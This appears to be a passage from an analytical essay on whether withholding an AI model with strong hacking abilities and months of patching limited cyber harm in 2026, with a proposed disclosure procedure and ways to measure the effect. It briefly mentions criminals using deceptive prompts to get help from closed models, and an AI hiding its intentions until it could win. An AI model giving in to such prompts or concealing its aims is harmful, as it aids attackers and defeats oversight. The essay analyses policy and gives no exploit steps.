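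Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, gives a reason to expect limited harm. He says that attackers have historically exploited only 5% to 6% of known flaws and that this share isn't rising, according to UA.News' *OpenAI model helped identify a PHP vulnerability*. But if the share stays the same, attackers will exploit more flaws as the number of known flaws grows. Large technology companies and open-source projects now report about 600 serious flaws in a typical month, up from a couple of dozen a few years ago. At 5%, attackers would exploit about 30 of these a month instead of one or two. Daniel also says that the time between a public demonstration and its use in attack tools has fallen from a month or two to hours or days.

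Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing the hacking abilities of AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that AI has so far favoured defenders, who use it to fix flaws in bulk and monitor their networks. He still expects states to turn open-weight models into powerful weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a different reason to tolerate open weights. Criminal hacking does visible harm, so society can wait for the harm to appear and then respond, which might be impossible with an AI that hid its intentions until it could win. This argument holds as long as the damage comes gradually. Even then, nobody can recall the weights, so society can respond only by strengthening the targets.

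Lambert's argument is weakest where it infers from August what would have happened in April. GLM-5.3 came out after nearly five months of patching, whereas a leaked Mythos Preview could have been used against the software as it was before that work. The 63 days between the expected release of GLM-5.3's weights and his second article are also a short time in which to look for harm. WannaCry came 59 days after the patch that revealed the flaw it exploited, and its makers didn't first have to learn how to use a new AI model.

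### Did the months of patching limit the harm?

Fasano and colleagues say that withholding Mythos Preview gave trusted defenders a head start. On this view, October was bearable because attackers with GLM-5.3 found fewer openings than they would have in April.

Epoch AI's browser tests partly support this. GLM-5.3 failed to break into Chrome, which Google had patched heavily since the spring, although Chrome may have been the harder target all along. It broke into every version of Firefox tested, months after Mozilla's large clean-up. The claim is weaker still for volunteer-run software, because maintainers had fixed under 2% of the flaws in Anthropic's open-source records by September.

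Other explanations fit the low number of break-ins equally well. The open models may not have been good enough, as Hacktron's test suggests. Criminals may have lacked the skill to use them, or already had easier ways in, such as stolen passwords. Some break-ins may not have become known yet.

These possibilities lead to very different conclusions about April. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers with GLM-5.3 cause 6 units of harm a month. If the patching since April has removed 40% of the openings that they could have used, the same attackers would have caused 10 units in April:

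6 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 10

If it has removed 90%, they would have caused 60. The harm visible in October is the same in both cases, but Lambert would be roughly right in the first and badly wrong in the second.

### Did the leaders cause the strain?

Some critics blame the AI companies for much of October's trouble. Sundararajan argues that OpenAI's announcement on the day of the patches spread the news far beyond the security community, while volunteers were still trying to supply fixes. She also sees a conflict of interest, because the same companies sell both tools that help attackers and tools that protect against them. Tom's Hardware points out that the PHP flaws might have stayed harmless if no AI had shown how to exploit them.

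The timing gives this view some support, since attempts rose from thousands to millions within a day of the announcement. But the flaws would probably not have stayed secret for long. Wiz independently found the first one 18 days after Calif did, and somebody was trying to use the flaws on 17 October, before the public leaks. Publicity also helped defenders, since few companies fix two-thirds of their vulnerable machines in a week without an emergency.

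The critics are more persuasive about the workload. The leading developers' models find flaws faster than maintainers can repair them, and several disclosures in one week strained the specialists who respond to attacks. OpenAI said in October that it had already found several other significant flaws and expected similar findings to "increase sharply in the coming months". Its president, Greg Brockman, called the process for fixing PHP too slow and manual for what is coming.

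Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a five-stage procedure that OpenAI has proposed. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by having frontier models look for ways around it. They then warn the organisations that need time to prepare, such as hosting companies and firewall makers, and then governments. Once the plans are settled, they tell a wider circle, and after the release they help people install the patch. The organisers would choose whom to tell early according to how many others an organisation protects, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret.

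Every organisation added to that circle can prepare, but it can also leak the information, as happened with PHP. OpenAI asks for advice on this trade-off and on whether governments or operators should be allowed to use a flaw to patch systems that they own or manage but have lost access to. It also imagines permanently scanning the whole internet to warn owners or repair their systems directly. That would help with machines that nobody maintains, such as the Plex servers, but it would give someone standing access to other people's computers.

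### Why nobody can settle it from 2026 alone

Researchers can't cleanly measure what withholding Mythos Preview or the patching achieved, because several causes overlapped in 2026. Closed models improved, criminals used deceptive prompts to get help from some of them, Zhipu AI published GLM-5.3, and publicity prompted both attacks and repairs. Isolating the effect of withholding would require comparing 2026 with a version of the year in which Anthropic published the weights in April. Isolating the effect of the patching would require a version in which Anthropic withheld the model from defenders too. Because Anthropic withheld the model by choice, the case is also a more direct test of the value of a lead than of the value of a law.

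As a partial control, researchers could run GLM-5.3 on the March and September versions of the same programs, without telling it about later fixes. If it could break into 15 of 20 March versions but only 5 of the September ones, patching would have removed two-thirds of the openings it could use. Equal results would be strong evidence that the head start did not help. Comparing software that Anthropic's partners searched with similar software they did not search would be less reliable, because the partners started with the most important programs, which attackers also prefer.

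The Lawfare article from May lists figures that governments could have been collecting since then, including how many unknown flaws each new model finds, how serious they are, whether suppliers patch them, and how many of the same flaws older and open-weight models can find. With those figures from before and after August, analysts could at least see whether attackers' opportunities were shrinking. It may already be too late to study GLM-5.3's effect separately. Ament and colleagues expected Moonshot to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and Moonshot's own data suggest that this model may be better at this kind of work.
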